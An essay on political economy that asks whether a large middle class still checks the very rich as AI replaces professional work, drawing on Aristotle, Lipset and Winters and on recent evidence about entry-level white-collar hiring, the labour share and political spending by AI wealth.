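# Does a broad middle class still check oligarchy when AI replaces professional and managerial work?

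## The argument that a middle class restrains the rich

Oligarchy is rule, or decisive influence over government, by a very small number of very rich people, and it can exist alongside elections. According to an old argument in political thought, a large middle class, meaning the people between the poor and the rich, checks oligarchy by making it hard or impossible for the very rich to turn money into government decisions that most citizens oppose. The idea goes back to Aristotle, and the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset gave it its best-known modern form in 1959. It is worth re-examining because AI systems now do a good deal of the work of lawyers, analysts, engineers and administrators, and much of today's middle class lives on salaries for that work.

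### Aristotle's middle citizens

Aristotle's *Politics*, a study of constitutions from the fourth century BC, divides the citizens of every state into the very rich, the very poor and those in between. He wanted the middle group to be large, partly because he thought people of moderate wealth were the most willing to listen to reason. In his view, the rich grow up in luxury and never learn to obey, so they can only rule as despots, while the very poor never learn to command. A city made up only of these two groups is a city of masters and slaves, where the rich despise the poor and the poor envy the rich. Citizens in the middle don't covet their neighbours' goods and don't own enough to tempt anyone, so they have little reason to plot, and faction is rarest where they are numerous. His evidence is thin, consisting mostly of a few admired lawgivers, including Solon, who came from the middle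 group.

Aristotle's other argument, which has lasted better, is that the middle class "turns the scale, and prevents either of the extremes from being ...". He preferred a middle class stronger than the rich and the poor combined. Failing that, he wanted it to be stronger than either one alone, so that it could defeat either by joining the other. This fallback fails if rich and poor combine against the middle. In chapter 12 of the same book, Aristotle argues that they won't, because they mistrust each other too much to take turns in office and would both sooner accept the middle class as arbiter.

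Aristotle judged the strength of a class by both its "quantity", meaning numbers, and its "quality", meaning freedom, wealth, education and good birth. In his account, oligarchy arises where the rich's advantage in quality outweighs their disadvantage in numbers. So a large middle class can still lose to the rich if it has little besides its size.

Aristotle's middle class protects the rich and the poor from each other, although he added that encroachments by the rich do more damage to a constitution than those of the people. He conceded that the middle form of government had "rarely, if ever, existed", because the middle class was seldom big enough.

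### Lipset's diamond

Lipset (1959), in *Some Social Requisites of Democracy*, tested the old claim with statistics. He defined democracy as a system with regular constitutional opportunities to change the people in office. He sorted the European and English-speaking countries into more and less democratic groups, did the same for Latin America, and compared averages. Income per head was $695 in the more democratic European and English-speaking group and $308 in the less democratic one. The more democratic group had 17 people per motor vehicle, and the less democratic group had 143. The more democratic group also scored higher on measures of industry, urbanization and schooling. The Latin American countries showed the same pattern at lower levels.

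Lipset gave several reasons why wealth goes with democracy, one of which directly concerns the middle class. Economic growth changes the shape of society from a tall pyramid with a wide, poor base to a diamond that is widest in the middle, and a large middle class calms political conflict because it can "reward moderate and democratic parties and penalize extremist groups". Two of his other reasons also help explain what restrains the rich. In a rich country, the people at the top can lose an election and some of their money without being ruined, so they have less reason to resist either loss. Prosperous and educated people also join associations, and a society full of independent associations has what he called countervailing power, which prevents the government or any single private interest from taking over all the means of politics.

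Lipset's evidence that a middle class restrains the rich is weaker than its fame suggests. He tabulated wealth, industry, urbanisation and education, but not the size of the middle class. The diamond-shaped society, with most people in the middle, was his explanation for why those measures correlate with democracy. He warned readers not to rely too heavily on the correlation, since Germany had been industrial, urban and well schooled and had still fallen to dictatorship, and he said that no reliable comparison of associations between countries existed. Lipset also used "oligarchy" to mean dictatorship by a small upper stratum, as in the Spain and Portugal of his day. A country with free elections would count as a success in his tables even if its richest citizens got their way on taxes year after year.

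### Oligarchy under elections

Jeffrey Winters, a political scientist at Northwestern University, is interested in that country. His book *Oligarchy* (2011), which La Vie des idées' *Billionaires Oligarchy within* reviews at length, defines oligarchs as people who control massive material resources that they can use to defend or enlarge their own wealth or exclusive position. They need not hold office. He defines oligarchy as "the politics of wealth defense by materially endowed actors". Winters distinguishes four types across history: warring oligarchs, who defend their property with their own weapons; ruling oligarchs, who govern together; sultanistic oligarchies, where one strongman protects and disciplines the rest; and civil oligarchies, where a state under law protects everyone's property. Oligarchs in a civil oligarchy don't face threats to seize their property, so they fight over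 taxes instead.

In *Oligarchy in the United States?* (2009), Winters and Page argued that the very rich can prevail without holding office, conspiring or even taking much part in politics, so oligarchy can coexist with elections. Winters's Material Power Index expresses a person's income or wealth as a multiple of the average for the bottom 90 percent of Americans. In his essay for The American Interest, *Oligarchy and Democracy* (2011), the richest score about 10,000 by income and 30,000 by wealth. People just above the 90th percentile of income, including many successful professionals, score between four and seven. Winters grants that no formula converts money into political power, so the index measures people's material resources, not their political influence.

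He uses the early American income tax as his example, and it casts doubt on the idea that greater numbers restrain the rich. From 1913 the tax fell only on the top 1 percent, and the First World War pushed the highest rate from 7 percent to 77 percent. The richest taxpayers lobbied to shift the burden to the "mass affluent" below them, a group about a hundred times as numerous. Many of the richest also stopped filing returns. Between 1916 and 1925 filings by the rich fell by half on average, and in 1921 people with incomes above $1 million filed at a tenth of the 1916 rate. The mass affluent had neither the lawyers nor the nerve to do the same, and their filings rose by 32 percent. Congress cut taxes on the richest in 1921, 1924 and 1926, and the burden shifted to the mass affluent.

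The American Interest essay treats this as proof that a few people with enormous fortunes can defeat a much larger group that is educated, prosperous and politically skilled. The case is good but narrow, because the tax reached only about a tenth of earners in an average year between 1913 and 1939, so the losers were an affluent minority and not a broad middle class. Winters's figures for the decades that followed fit Aristotle's argument better. Real working-class incomes doubled between about 1920 and 1955, a growing middle class took a larger share of the economy, and the richest 0.1 percent had real incomes 20 percent lower in 1955 than in 1915 to 1920. Winters credits the crash of 1929, the New Deal and the war, but someone who believes that a middle class restrains the rich could credit the middle class. The figures alone can't show which explanation is right.

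He has since hardened his view, writing in *The Blind Spot* (2026) that "the rich dominate us not despite democracy but through it" (quoted in Prospect's *Democracy's terrible secret*). The reviewer in La Vie des idées had already asked of the earlier book what a country would have to look like not to be an oligarchy, if any politics of wealth defence counts as one. The reviewer preferred to speak of "oligarchic elements" in places where the very rich mainly control their own tax rates. The objection is sound, and a reason to reserve "oligarchy" for decisive influence, the ability to get decisions that most citizens oppose and to get them easily. On that definition, a check on the rich can fail on taxes and still work on other issues.

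### Three ways to be middle class

"Middle" is as hard to define as "oligarchy". Brookings' *Who is the American middle class?* compares twelve definitions, and depending on which is used, the middle class includes about a third of Americans or most of them. The three kinds of measure that matter for whether the middle class can restrain the rich are income, occupation and property.

The usual American definition of the middle class by income comes from Pew Research Center (2024), which counts a household as middle-income if it receives between two-thirds of the national median and double the median, adjusted for household size. For a family of three, NewsNation's *Are you still in the middle class?* puts that range at about $60,900 to $182,600 in 2024 dollars. AEI's *The Middle Class Is Shrinking Because of a Booming Upper Middle Class* (2026) points out that, because these lines move with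 the median, the middle class shrinks if most incomes rise by 60 percent and those lower down rise by 55 percent. Suppose the median is $90,000, which puts the lower line at $60,000, and a household earns $61,000. After the rise, the line is $96,000 and the household earns $94,550, so it has dropped out of the middle class even though it is much better off. Reports of a shrinking middle class therefore need checking before anyone draws political conclusions from them.

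The middle class can be defined by occupation. Barbara and John Ehrenreich, writing for the American left, gave its upper part a lasting name, the professional-managerial class. *The Professional-Managerial Class* (Ehrenreich and Ehrenreich, 1977) defines its members as "salaried mental workers who do not own the means of production" and says their main function is to reproduce capitalist culture and class relations, which keeps the arrangement between owners and workers going. Teachers and advertising writers do this openly, through ideas, while engineers and middle managers do it by designing and directing other people's work. The Ehrenreichs' "very crude" estimate put 20 to 25 percent of Americans in this class, 65 to 70 percent in the working class, 8 to 10 percent in an "old middle class" of shopkeepers, independent farmers and self-employed professionals, and 1 to 2 percent in the ruling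 class. They acknowledged that the boundaries were unclear, since a registered nurse, for example, might supervise a hundred people or none.

The category can be used without accepting the Marxist theory of what these people are for, but one part of that theory bears on AI. The Ehrenreichs called the class derivative, meaning that it exists because the economy produces enough surplus to pay it and because owners need somebody to do this work. Such a class has reason to worry when owners can meet that need another way.

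By property, what counts is what a household owns. Aristotle thought in these terms when he wished citizens "a moderate and sufficient property".

The three measures can classify the same people quite differently. Imagine a lawyer with a salary of $150,000, married to someone who earns $50,000, with one child. They have a $600,000 house, a $480,000 mortgage and a few thousand dollars in shares.

| Measure | Where the household stands | If the law firm no longer needs the lawyer |
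|---|---|---|
| Income | Above the middle, at $200,000 | Below the middle, at $50,000 |
| Occupation | Professional-managerial class | The same training, without the post |
| Property | A modest owner, with $120,000 in the house | The same house, and a mortgage that one smaller salary has to carry |

This family's income drops straight from above the middle class to below it, while its property has hardly changed so far. The house never gave the family the kind of power Winters means, though. In an interview, FORO's *Beyond Elites* (2025), he says that a home, a car or a small shop adds little to its owner's vote and voice. Property brings political power only at a far larger scale.

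Aristotle's moderate citizen could support himself from the land or workshop he owned, whereas a lawyer today mostly sells skilled work to an employer. On the Ehrenreichs' figures, salaried professionals and managers already outnumbered the old self-employed middle class by more than two to one in the 1970s. This reliance on salaries makes AI relevant to the argument, because software that drafts contracts, for example, can lower the price of a lawyer's skill or remove the need to hire the lawyer. AI can therefore directly weaken whatever standing the middle class draws from its salaries, but can only indirectly affect the standing it draws from property or the vote. The middle of the income distribution also includes many electricians, nurses and drivers, whose trades AI may affect quite differently.

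### What the check consists of

"The middle class restrains the rich" bundles together several mechanisms, which could fail separately. There are five:

1. Deciding votes. Where neither the rich nor the poor can win alone, whoever wants to govern has to satisfy the people in between. This is Aristotle's scale, moved into the polling station.
2. Leverage from being needed. A group has leverage when it can impose a loss on the powerful by withdrawing its work, its taxes or its cooperation. The rich Americans who stopped filing tax returns after 1916 had it, and the affluent people below them did not.
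3. Demand as customers. If owners grow rich by selling to a prosperous middle class, they have a reason of their own to keep it prosperous.
4. Allegiance. Professionals can side with the very rich or against them. Many are in the business of serving them: FORO's interview describes "armies of lawyers, accountants, wealth management specialists, and lobbyists" who defend large fortunes from taxation. The political sociologist Barrington Moore tied democracy to a middle class strong enough to stand on its own feet.
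5. Organised opposition. Scattered discontent has to become unions, parties or associations before it costs anyone anything, which is the job Lipset gave to his countervailing powers.

People disagree about whether the middle class can still restrain the rich when AI does professional and managerial work. Some argue that the check weakens, because a middle class that loses its salaries also loses its bargaining power and the means to organise. Others argue that it gets stronger, because professionals who no longer have a stake in the existing order will turn their skills against concentrated wealth. Still others reject the premise, arguing either that the middle class was never the main restraint on the very rich or that AI is not eroding the middle class.

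## How much professional and managerial work AI has replaced

By late 2026, AI had eliminated more job openings than existing jobs for the salaried middle class. American employers have hired fewer people in their early twenties into the office occupations where AI is most useful, while experienced people in those occupations have mostly kept their jobs. Researchers still disagree about how much of the drop in hiring AI caused. "Middle class" is defined here by occupation, as the professionals, managers and office staff who live on salaries.

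Public debate tends to confuse four things: what AI can do, what employers use it for, how many people have lost jobs to it, and how many were never hired because of it. The numbers get much smaller from the first to the third, so it matters which one a headline refers to.

### What AI can do and what employers use it for

An exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could perform or speed up. Researchers take the US Labor Department's list of the tasks in each job, judge which ones AI could help with or do, and combine those judgments into a score. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) summarises the best-known results: language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 percent of American workers, and at least half the tasks of nearly a fifth. Well-paid occupations with highly educated workers score highest, whereas earlier automation mostly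 affected routine work in the middle of the skill range.

A high vulnerability score is a poor predictor of job loss. *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, cites a prominent attempt to identify jobs that could move abroad, which marked roughly a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable. Ten years later, most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth.

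The scores also differ from one another, though they are similar for some jobs, such as janitor. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared five of them and found that they differ most for occupations with middling scores, perhaps because those jobs mix very different tasks. Scores based on what AI could do are also higher than scores based on records of what people do with it, partly because the first type ignores the cost of running the AI. Usage records are biased too, because chat logs overrepresent generic activities such as editing and programming. The existing scores explain only about half of the variation in which workers have taken up AI.

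Actual use is well short of potential use. In the Gallup surveys that Bloom and Makridis analysed, 27.8 percent of Democrats and 22.5 percent of Republicans used AI at work at least weekly at the end of 2025. Much of that use was augmentation, in which AI makes workers more productive but they are still needed. Anthropic examined a sample from 2 million conversations with Claude and found that AI was mostly helping people do their jobs, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). Those conversations date from 2025, before the more capable systems now on sale.

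### Jobs lost and people never hired

Too few people have lost jobs to AI so far for the losses to show in national data. American unemployment stood at 4.2 percent in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory had reviewed 18 months of the company's research and written that he saw no significant effect on the US labour market yet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that June that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property" of the technology. Amodei was describing the future, so his claim is compatible with McCrory's.

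The most detailed evidence comes from the records of ADP, a company that runs payroll for other firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses them to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure. The firms together had between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent. In the most exposed group it rose by about 4 percent, which is a mild slowdown at worst.

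Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, they would have had 110 young workers for every 100 they had in 2022. They had 89, which is 19 percent fewer, and this is the headline finding. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent.

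The still widely cited figure of 16 percent comes from the earlier version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used data to September 2025 and adjusted for shocks that hit whole firms. The newer figure of 19 percent leaves out that adjustment, so the two can't be compared to show a trend. By the newer method, the shortfall was already 15 percent in July 2025.

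Employment fell because employers hired fewer people, not because more workers left. Departures, including both quits and dismissals, became rarer after 2022 at every age. Among young workers, they fell at least as much in occupations highly exposed to AI as in those with little exposure. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from California of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees, so AI may have caused some dismissals.

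They also used Anthropic's classification of Claude conversations to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where people mostly work with it. The job losses among young workers appear in the first group. An occupation one standard deviation higher on the automation measure had about 10 percent lower employment growth for ages 22 to 25, and the association shrinks steadily with age. For workers over 40, more collaborative use was associated with slightly higher employment. The effect likely varies with age because AI is good at the knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what new graduates offer employers, while senior workers also have years of practical experience that was never written down.

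Government records on graduates show the same pattern. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, scored college majors by the jobs that recent graduates with each major usually take, using data from before AI could have affected the scores. Computer science, accounting, journalism and engineering were among the most exposed, and nursing and education among the least. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, reports that for the most exposed majors, the chance of having a job soon after graduation fell by five percentage points and first earnings fell by 13 percent. These losses are about as large as those from graduating into a large recession. Roughly half of the lost earnings came from lower pay in the industries that normally employ these graduates, and the rest came from graduates ending up in lower-paid industries such as restaurants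 and retail. The losses shrink as graduates move further from their first job, but they remain substantial for the most exposed majors, and there aren't enough years of data to know whether they disappear.

### The 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026, the labour-market research group Burning Glass Institute and the retraining nonprofit RAISE US published a much-quoted estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic growth would predict. The researchers wrote that "the missing workers aren't being laid off" (quoted in Irwin and Brown, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026); employers didn't hire them in the first place. RAISE US gets money from two dozen large companies and philanthropies, according to The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026).

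A researcher computes such a gap by fitting a growth rate to a period before the disruption, extending it to the present, and subtracting actual employment. Burning Glass and RAISE US used 2005 to 2019 as the base period. That trend projects about 33.4 million jobs, but the actual number is about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 4 or 5 percent. White-collar employment fell by about 700,000 between April 2023 and the report. If it had stayed flat, the gap would still be about 800,000, so around half of the missing jobs were never created.

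The result depends heavily on the assumed trend line. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* applies the same method to finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services, which it treats as the white-collar economy. Using 2015 to 2019 as the base period, it finds a gap of 3 million jobs, or about 8 percent, by early 2026. Jobs in those industries grew by 1.9 percent a year in the base period. If Levanon had assumed 1.4 percent instead, the gap after six years would be roughly 1.9 million, and nobody can observe what growth would have been without AI. The gap also includes the effects of anything else that changed after 2019, such as any slowdown in the supply of workers. Burning Glass and RAISE US warn that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for some of the gap they found.

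The fall in white-collar employment in the Burning Glass figures seems to conflict with other data. *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a Washington think tank close to the labour movement, counts workers by occupation in the government's household survey. Between 2023 and the year to March 2026, employment rose by 3.1 percent in professional occupations, 4.9 percent in management, business and finance, and 2.9 percent in office support. Only sales employment fell, by 0.4 percent. The most likely explanation is that Burning Glass defines "white-collar" more narrowly. Its 31.9 million jobs are only about a fifth of American employment, while EPI's professional category includes nurses and teachers, whose work AI has affected much less. If that's right, the decline is limited to core office jobs and doesn't extend to all professionals.

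A smaller finding in the November report is easier to interpret because it compares industries over the same years. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average, while across the broader economy it had hardly changed.

### Unemployment in Sweden

In Sweden, more white-collar workers are out of work. The trade union confederation LO, whose unions mainly represent blue-collar workers, matched unemployment records for 369 occupations with an AI exposure score (Farrahi and Enfeldt, 2026, *Sweden’s White-Collar Workers Now Bear the Brunt of Unemployment*). Between November 2022 and July 2026, the number of people registered as unemployed rose by 45 percent in white-collar occupations and fell by 6 percent in blue-collar ones. New vacancies fell by about 49 percent in white-collar occupations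 and 28 percent in blue-collar ones. In the financial crisis and the pandemic, blue-collar workers had suffered most.

LO then divided the occupations into quarters by exposure. White-collar unemployment rose by about 10 percent in the second-lowest quarter, 41 percent in the next, and 47 percent in the most exposed. These figures are weak evidence of a steady gradient, because about 90 percent of white-collar workers are in the top two quarters, where the increases differ by only six points. The 10 percent figure comes from the small remainder. Percentage increases also depend on each group's starting level, which the article doesn't give. Farrahi and Enfeldt say that a downturn and tighter monetary policy arrived at the same time as generative AI, and that their figures don't prove AI was the cause.

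Other assessments of Sweden are milder. A council of labour-market organisations concluded that AI was mainly changing tasks and skill requirements rather than eliminating jobs, according to AI Sweden's *New report on AI's impact on the labor market* (2026). In the International Monetary Fund paper *Labor Market Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Tang (2026) expects Sweden's workforce to gain more from AI than the EU average, but expects information and communication technology professionals to face an elevated threat.

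### Lower pay instead of fewer jobs

Employers who need less of someone's work can keep the person but cut their pay or let it lag. Edlich and Slok, who both work for the investment firm Apollo Global Management, think American firms are doing this. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using Anthropic's usage data to identify those with high exposure to AI, and examined whether pay and employment in those occupations changed course after 2023. They estimate a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth and found no detectable effect on the number of jobs.

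The employment result doesn't contradict the payroll study. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so a sharp fall among them could easily go unnoticed in a total for all ages. The pay results do conflict, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations. Base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which might explain the conflict, but those matter most to high earners, and Edlich and Slok found no significant effect on high earners. Their biggest effect by far, 24.3 percent, is on service workers. Professionals and technical staff use AI most, so this suggests that something besides AI affected the estimate. If the general pattern still holds, AI has not yet hurt well-paid professionals.

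### Over-hiring, interest rates and remote work

Many firms overhired in 2021 and 2022, and a hiring freeze afterwards would look a lot like the effect of AI. The payroll data show some of this pattern: employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, and has since fallen by about 30. The fall had reversed the pandemic gain by November 2022, but the relative decline continued for more than three years after that. Dropping computer occupations from the data barely changes the estimate. Levanon adds that the information industry, the one closest to "tech", accounts for less than a tenth of his 3 million missing jobs, while banks, insurers and consultancies that never hired rapidly also have big shortfalls.

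Higher interest rates are harder to rule out as a cause. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the estimated decline for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations barely changed, from 17.9 percentage points to 17.8. But they concede that their sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mainly picks up industries that make or build things, so it may miss the effect of higher borrowing costs on software companies. The better argument against the interest-rate explanation is that the gap kept widening after rates stabilised and then fell.

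Remote work is another proposed explanation. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimate that it accounts for much of the rise in unemployment among young graduates, because novices are harder to train at a distance, according to a summary in McKinsey Quarterly. Adjusting for remote work in the payroll data only reduces the decline from about 18 points to 15, but other researchers using online professional profiles found that it explained far more.

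The AI explanation weakens most when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of college graduates in each occupation, which halves the decline to about 9 points. This adjustment removes part of the effect under study if AI replaces the knowledge that colleges teach, but the smaller number is more accurate if graduates are struggling for some other reason. Some evidence supports the second view. Cleveland Fed economists, cited in All4Ed (2026), found that graduates' chances of finding a job have been declining for decades, since well before AI.

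ADP's clients may also be unusual. In the Census Bureau's large household survey, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell 2.2 points behind that in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024, a gap within the margin of error. The gap in ADP's data for the same period was 13.2 points. ADP's sample leans towards large firms, which may have cut back more. This is probably the best reason not to apply the 19 percent figure to the whole country, although separate evidence on graduates' earnings makes it hard to dismiss the decline as peculiar to ADP's data.

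The timing also makes AI a much better explanation for the widening since 2025 than for the start of the decline. Orr and colleagues found that graduates in majors exposed to AI began to do worse immediately after ChatGPT's release, which seems too soon for AI to have been the cause. On a standard test of software engineering, AI systems solved 4.4 percent of the problems in 2023 and 71.7 percent in 2024. Employers who stopped hiring junior programmers in early 2023 can't have had AI doing the programming, although some may have held back because they expected that it soon would.

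### Studies that find little or nothing

EPI's economists are sceptical that AI is driving the job market. Young graduates work in occupations far more exposed to AI than young people without degrees do, so if AI were the cause, graduates should be doing worse. Instead, unemployment rose by similar amounts in both groups. The comparison is useful, but it misses graduates who take jobs that don't use their degrees. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a restaurant counts as employed, and Orr and colleagues found graduates making moves of this kind.

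Bloom and Makridis report that Humlum and Vestergaard linked a survey of workers in Denmark to official records and found that workers' tasks changed, but using chatbots had almost no effect on their earnings or hours in the first two years. This is good evidence about people who already had jobs, but a study of workers' earnings leaves out people whom employers decided not to hire.

Burning Glass Institute's *In the news* lists a September 2026 Economist article headlined "The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here" and a Wall Street Journal article from two days later that described one of the best job markets in years for Americans without college degrees. A boom like this can still leave fewer jobs for people who expected to become analysts. White-collar employment fell by 700,000 while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

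### Managers and mid-career staff

American employment figures do not yet show the cuts to middle management that AI is usually predicted to bring. EPI's figure for management, business and financial occupations is up 19.2 percent since 2019, the fastest growth of any group it tracks. The category also includes accountants and financial specialists, so it could hide cuts to middle management at particular companies, but cuts large enough to matter for the class as a whole would be difficult to miss. McKinsey, which sells advice to managers and so may have an interest in the result, forecasts more growth. Its report *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) lists management among the occupations expected to gain most over the next decade, while office support, retail and transport lose jobs. More than 70 percent of the jobs in decline are in the lower-paid two-fifths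 of the workforce.

Mid-career professionals have kept their jobs, though many are stuck in them. Boston's *Sidetracked at Mid-Career* summarises a study by the Burning Glass Institute and New York University, which found that about 24 percent have gone five years or more without a meaningful promotion and with real pay growth below 5 percent. AI did not start this stagnation, because anyone who had been stuck for five years by 2026 got stuck in 2021 or earlier, before any of the present tools existed.

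### Scenarios for 2030

Forecasts depend on how quickly employers hand work that people still do over to AI. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute in September, presents a model that makes the assumptions explicit. The model treats the economy as a huge number of individual pieces of work, such as one review of one contract, and a person or a machine does each piece, whichever is cheaper. In the model, as AI improves, machines become cheaper for more pieces, and demand falls for knowledge workers, defined as everyone in management, professional, sales and office jobs. Some of them have to find a different occupation, which takes time and leaves people unemployed meanwhile.

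The model assumes that different kinds of work are poor substitutes for one another. For example, cheap architectural drawings make more building projects worthwhile, so builders' wages go up. This is why pay grows faster for non-office work than for office work in every scenario.

| Scenario | US output in 2030, compared with no AI | Knowledge workers in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6 percent higher | Little change in jobs or pay |
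| Substantial | 8.3 percent higher | 4 percent fewer jobs, with pay roughly flat |
| Extreme | 32.4 percent higher | Nearly one in five unemployed, with pay 11.5 percent lower than without AI |

In the substantial scenario of Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, AI could do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but people still do most of it without AI because adoption lags. Knowledge workers fall only from 62.2 to 59.7 percent of the workforce. In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's knowledge work by 2030, and workers' share of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent.

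Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to their three scenarios. They asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI, and the median answers, fed into the model, gave a result close to the substantial scenario. That result reflects opinion and doesn't show which scenario is right. Present data can't settle the question either, because nearly all of the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027. Job figures that show little change in 2026 are consistent with the start of both the modest scenario and the extreme one.

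Some of the economists who reviewed the model doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, and some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario already understated what the data show. The model also treats all knowledge workers as alike, without distinguishing young from old or juniors from partners, so it can't reproduce the one pattern that researchers have found.

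### The size of the class

That pattern shrinks a profession slowly. Suppose careers last forty years and each year's intake falls by a fifth and stays there, which is close to the payroll study's shortfall. The profession then loses about half a percent of its members a year, so it is 5 percent smaller after ten years and takes the full forty to lose a fifth. So far, the salaried middle class is still nearly its old size, but it is getting older as fewer people enter at the bottom, so "hollowed out" is the wrong description. Layoffs of experienced staff would shrink it much faster, and the extreme scenario assumes something similar, but they haven't happened on any significant scale.

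Graduates who don't get into professional work may still earn a middle-class income, depending on the job they find instead. One who ends up in retail leaves the middle class by occupation and quite possibly by income. One who becomes an electrician leaves it only by occupation, and in the extreme scenario wages outside knowledge work are 34 percent higher than they would have been without AI. The professional class could therefore shrink while the middle of the income distribution stays about the same size, with more tradespeople and fewer lawyers in it.

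## How AI wealth becomes political influence

When a company replaces employees with AI, much of the money it saves goes to the owners of companies that use or sell AI, though some may reach customers as lower prices and some pays for chips and electricity. Whether those owners gain power over government depends on how few of them there are and what their money can buy.

### From wages to profits

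The labour share, the part of income paid for work, is at its lowest on record in the United States. Workers received 52.8 percent of the value of nonfarm business output in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, in a series that begins in 1947 (Nordqvist, 2026, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*). A Commerce Department measure compares employees' pay and benefits with all income earned in the country, and leaves out what the self-employed earn. It fell to 49.6 percent in the third quarter, which puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 below half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

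AI did not start this decline, which began two decades before ChatGPT. The labour share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to a speech by the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Both measures also exaggerate what owners gain, because the income they count as not going to workers includes money that firms need to replace old equipment. AI chips go out of date within a few years, so a boom in data centres can push the measured labour share down before any owner is richer.

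The economist Paul Krugman expects AI to speed up the decline in the labour share. Krugman (2026) argues in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* that data centres absorb vast amounts of capital and employ very few people, so investing in them instead of in factories and housing lowers demand for workers across the economy. He predicts slower wage growth, and possibly falling real wages, without mass unemployment. On this account, the cost of building AI can reduce the labour share even if no employer uses it to replace anyone.

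Krugman argues more broadly that a falling labour share strengthens oligarchy. A small group owns most capital, so a shift from wages to profits moves income, and in his view political dominance too, from the many to the very few. If everyone owned the same amount of capital, people would gain as shareholders what they lost as employees. He argues that inequality grew between 1980 and 2000 mainly because earnings became more unequal, and has grown since then mainly because of income from assets.

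### How few the owners are

The Federal Reserve's accounts of household wealth support his claim about ownership. In the mid-2020s the richest 1 percent of American households held about half of the shares that households own. The next 9 percent, which includes many successful professionals, held more than a third, and the poorer half of the country held about 1 percent. If AI moved $100 from wages to American shareholders, about $50 would go to the top 1 percent and about $1 to the poorer half of the country. AI profits may be more concentrated than this, because founders, staff and large investors own much of the newer AI companies, and ordinary savers could not buy shares in them during their fastest growth.

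The richest people can make very large political donations with a tiny share of their wealth. Google cofounder Sergey Brin gave about $102 million to a committee opposing a tax on California's billionaires in 2026, according to Hong (2026), in *Silicon Valley’s richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one*. Fortune magazine estimated that he would owe $13 billion under the tax. At the tax's 5 percent rate, that implies he owned around $260 billion, so he gave about 0.04 percent of his wealth. For the lawyer's family described earlier, with $120,000 in their house, the same share would be $47.

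The political influence that AI profits bring depends on how concentrated ownership is, as well as on the size of the profits. One person who gains a billion dollars from AI can spend it on politics without persuading anyone else, but a million shareholders who each gain $1,000 would have to organise before they could spend any of it on politics together.

### Lobbying, media and dependence

Elections are the most visible place to spend political money, but the very rich also pay lobbyists to influence the wording of laws after an election, whoever won it. Lobbyists work mostly on clauses that few voters will ever hear about. The preprint *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that AI gives technology companies more reason to seek this influence. Training and running AI takes so much computing power that it has concentrated capital and raised investment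 in fixed assets, which strengthens the industry's interest in regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. This makes sense because a company can't move a finished data centre when a state tightens its rules, so it has more to lose from a hostile regulator than a firm whose main assets are programmers. But this motive isn't evidence that AI companies have captured any regulator.

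A government that depends on AI investment can protect owners even when they don't ask for anything. Krugman says that spending on AI is crowding out investment in almost every other part of the economy. If he is right, a government that scared off AI investors would have little other investment to fall back on, and officials can see that without being lobbied. Rouhandeh (2026) writes in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* that the Trump administration has "bet its economic platform on the AI industry". People also move between government and AI companies. Fortune reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had hired Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army, two months after he resigned from the Pentagon.

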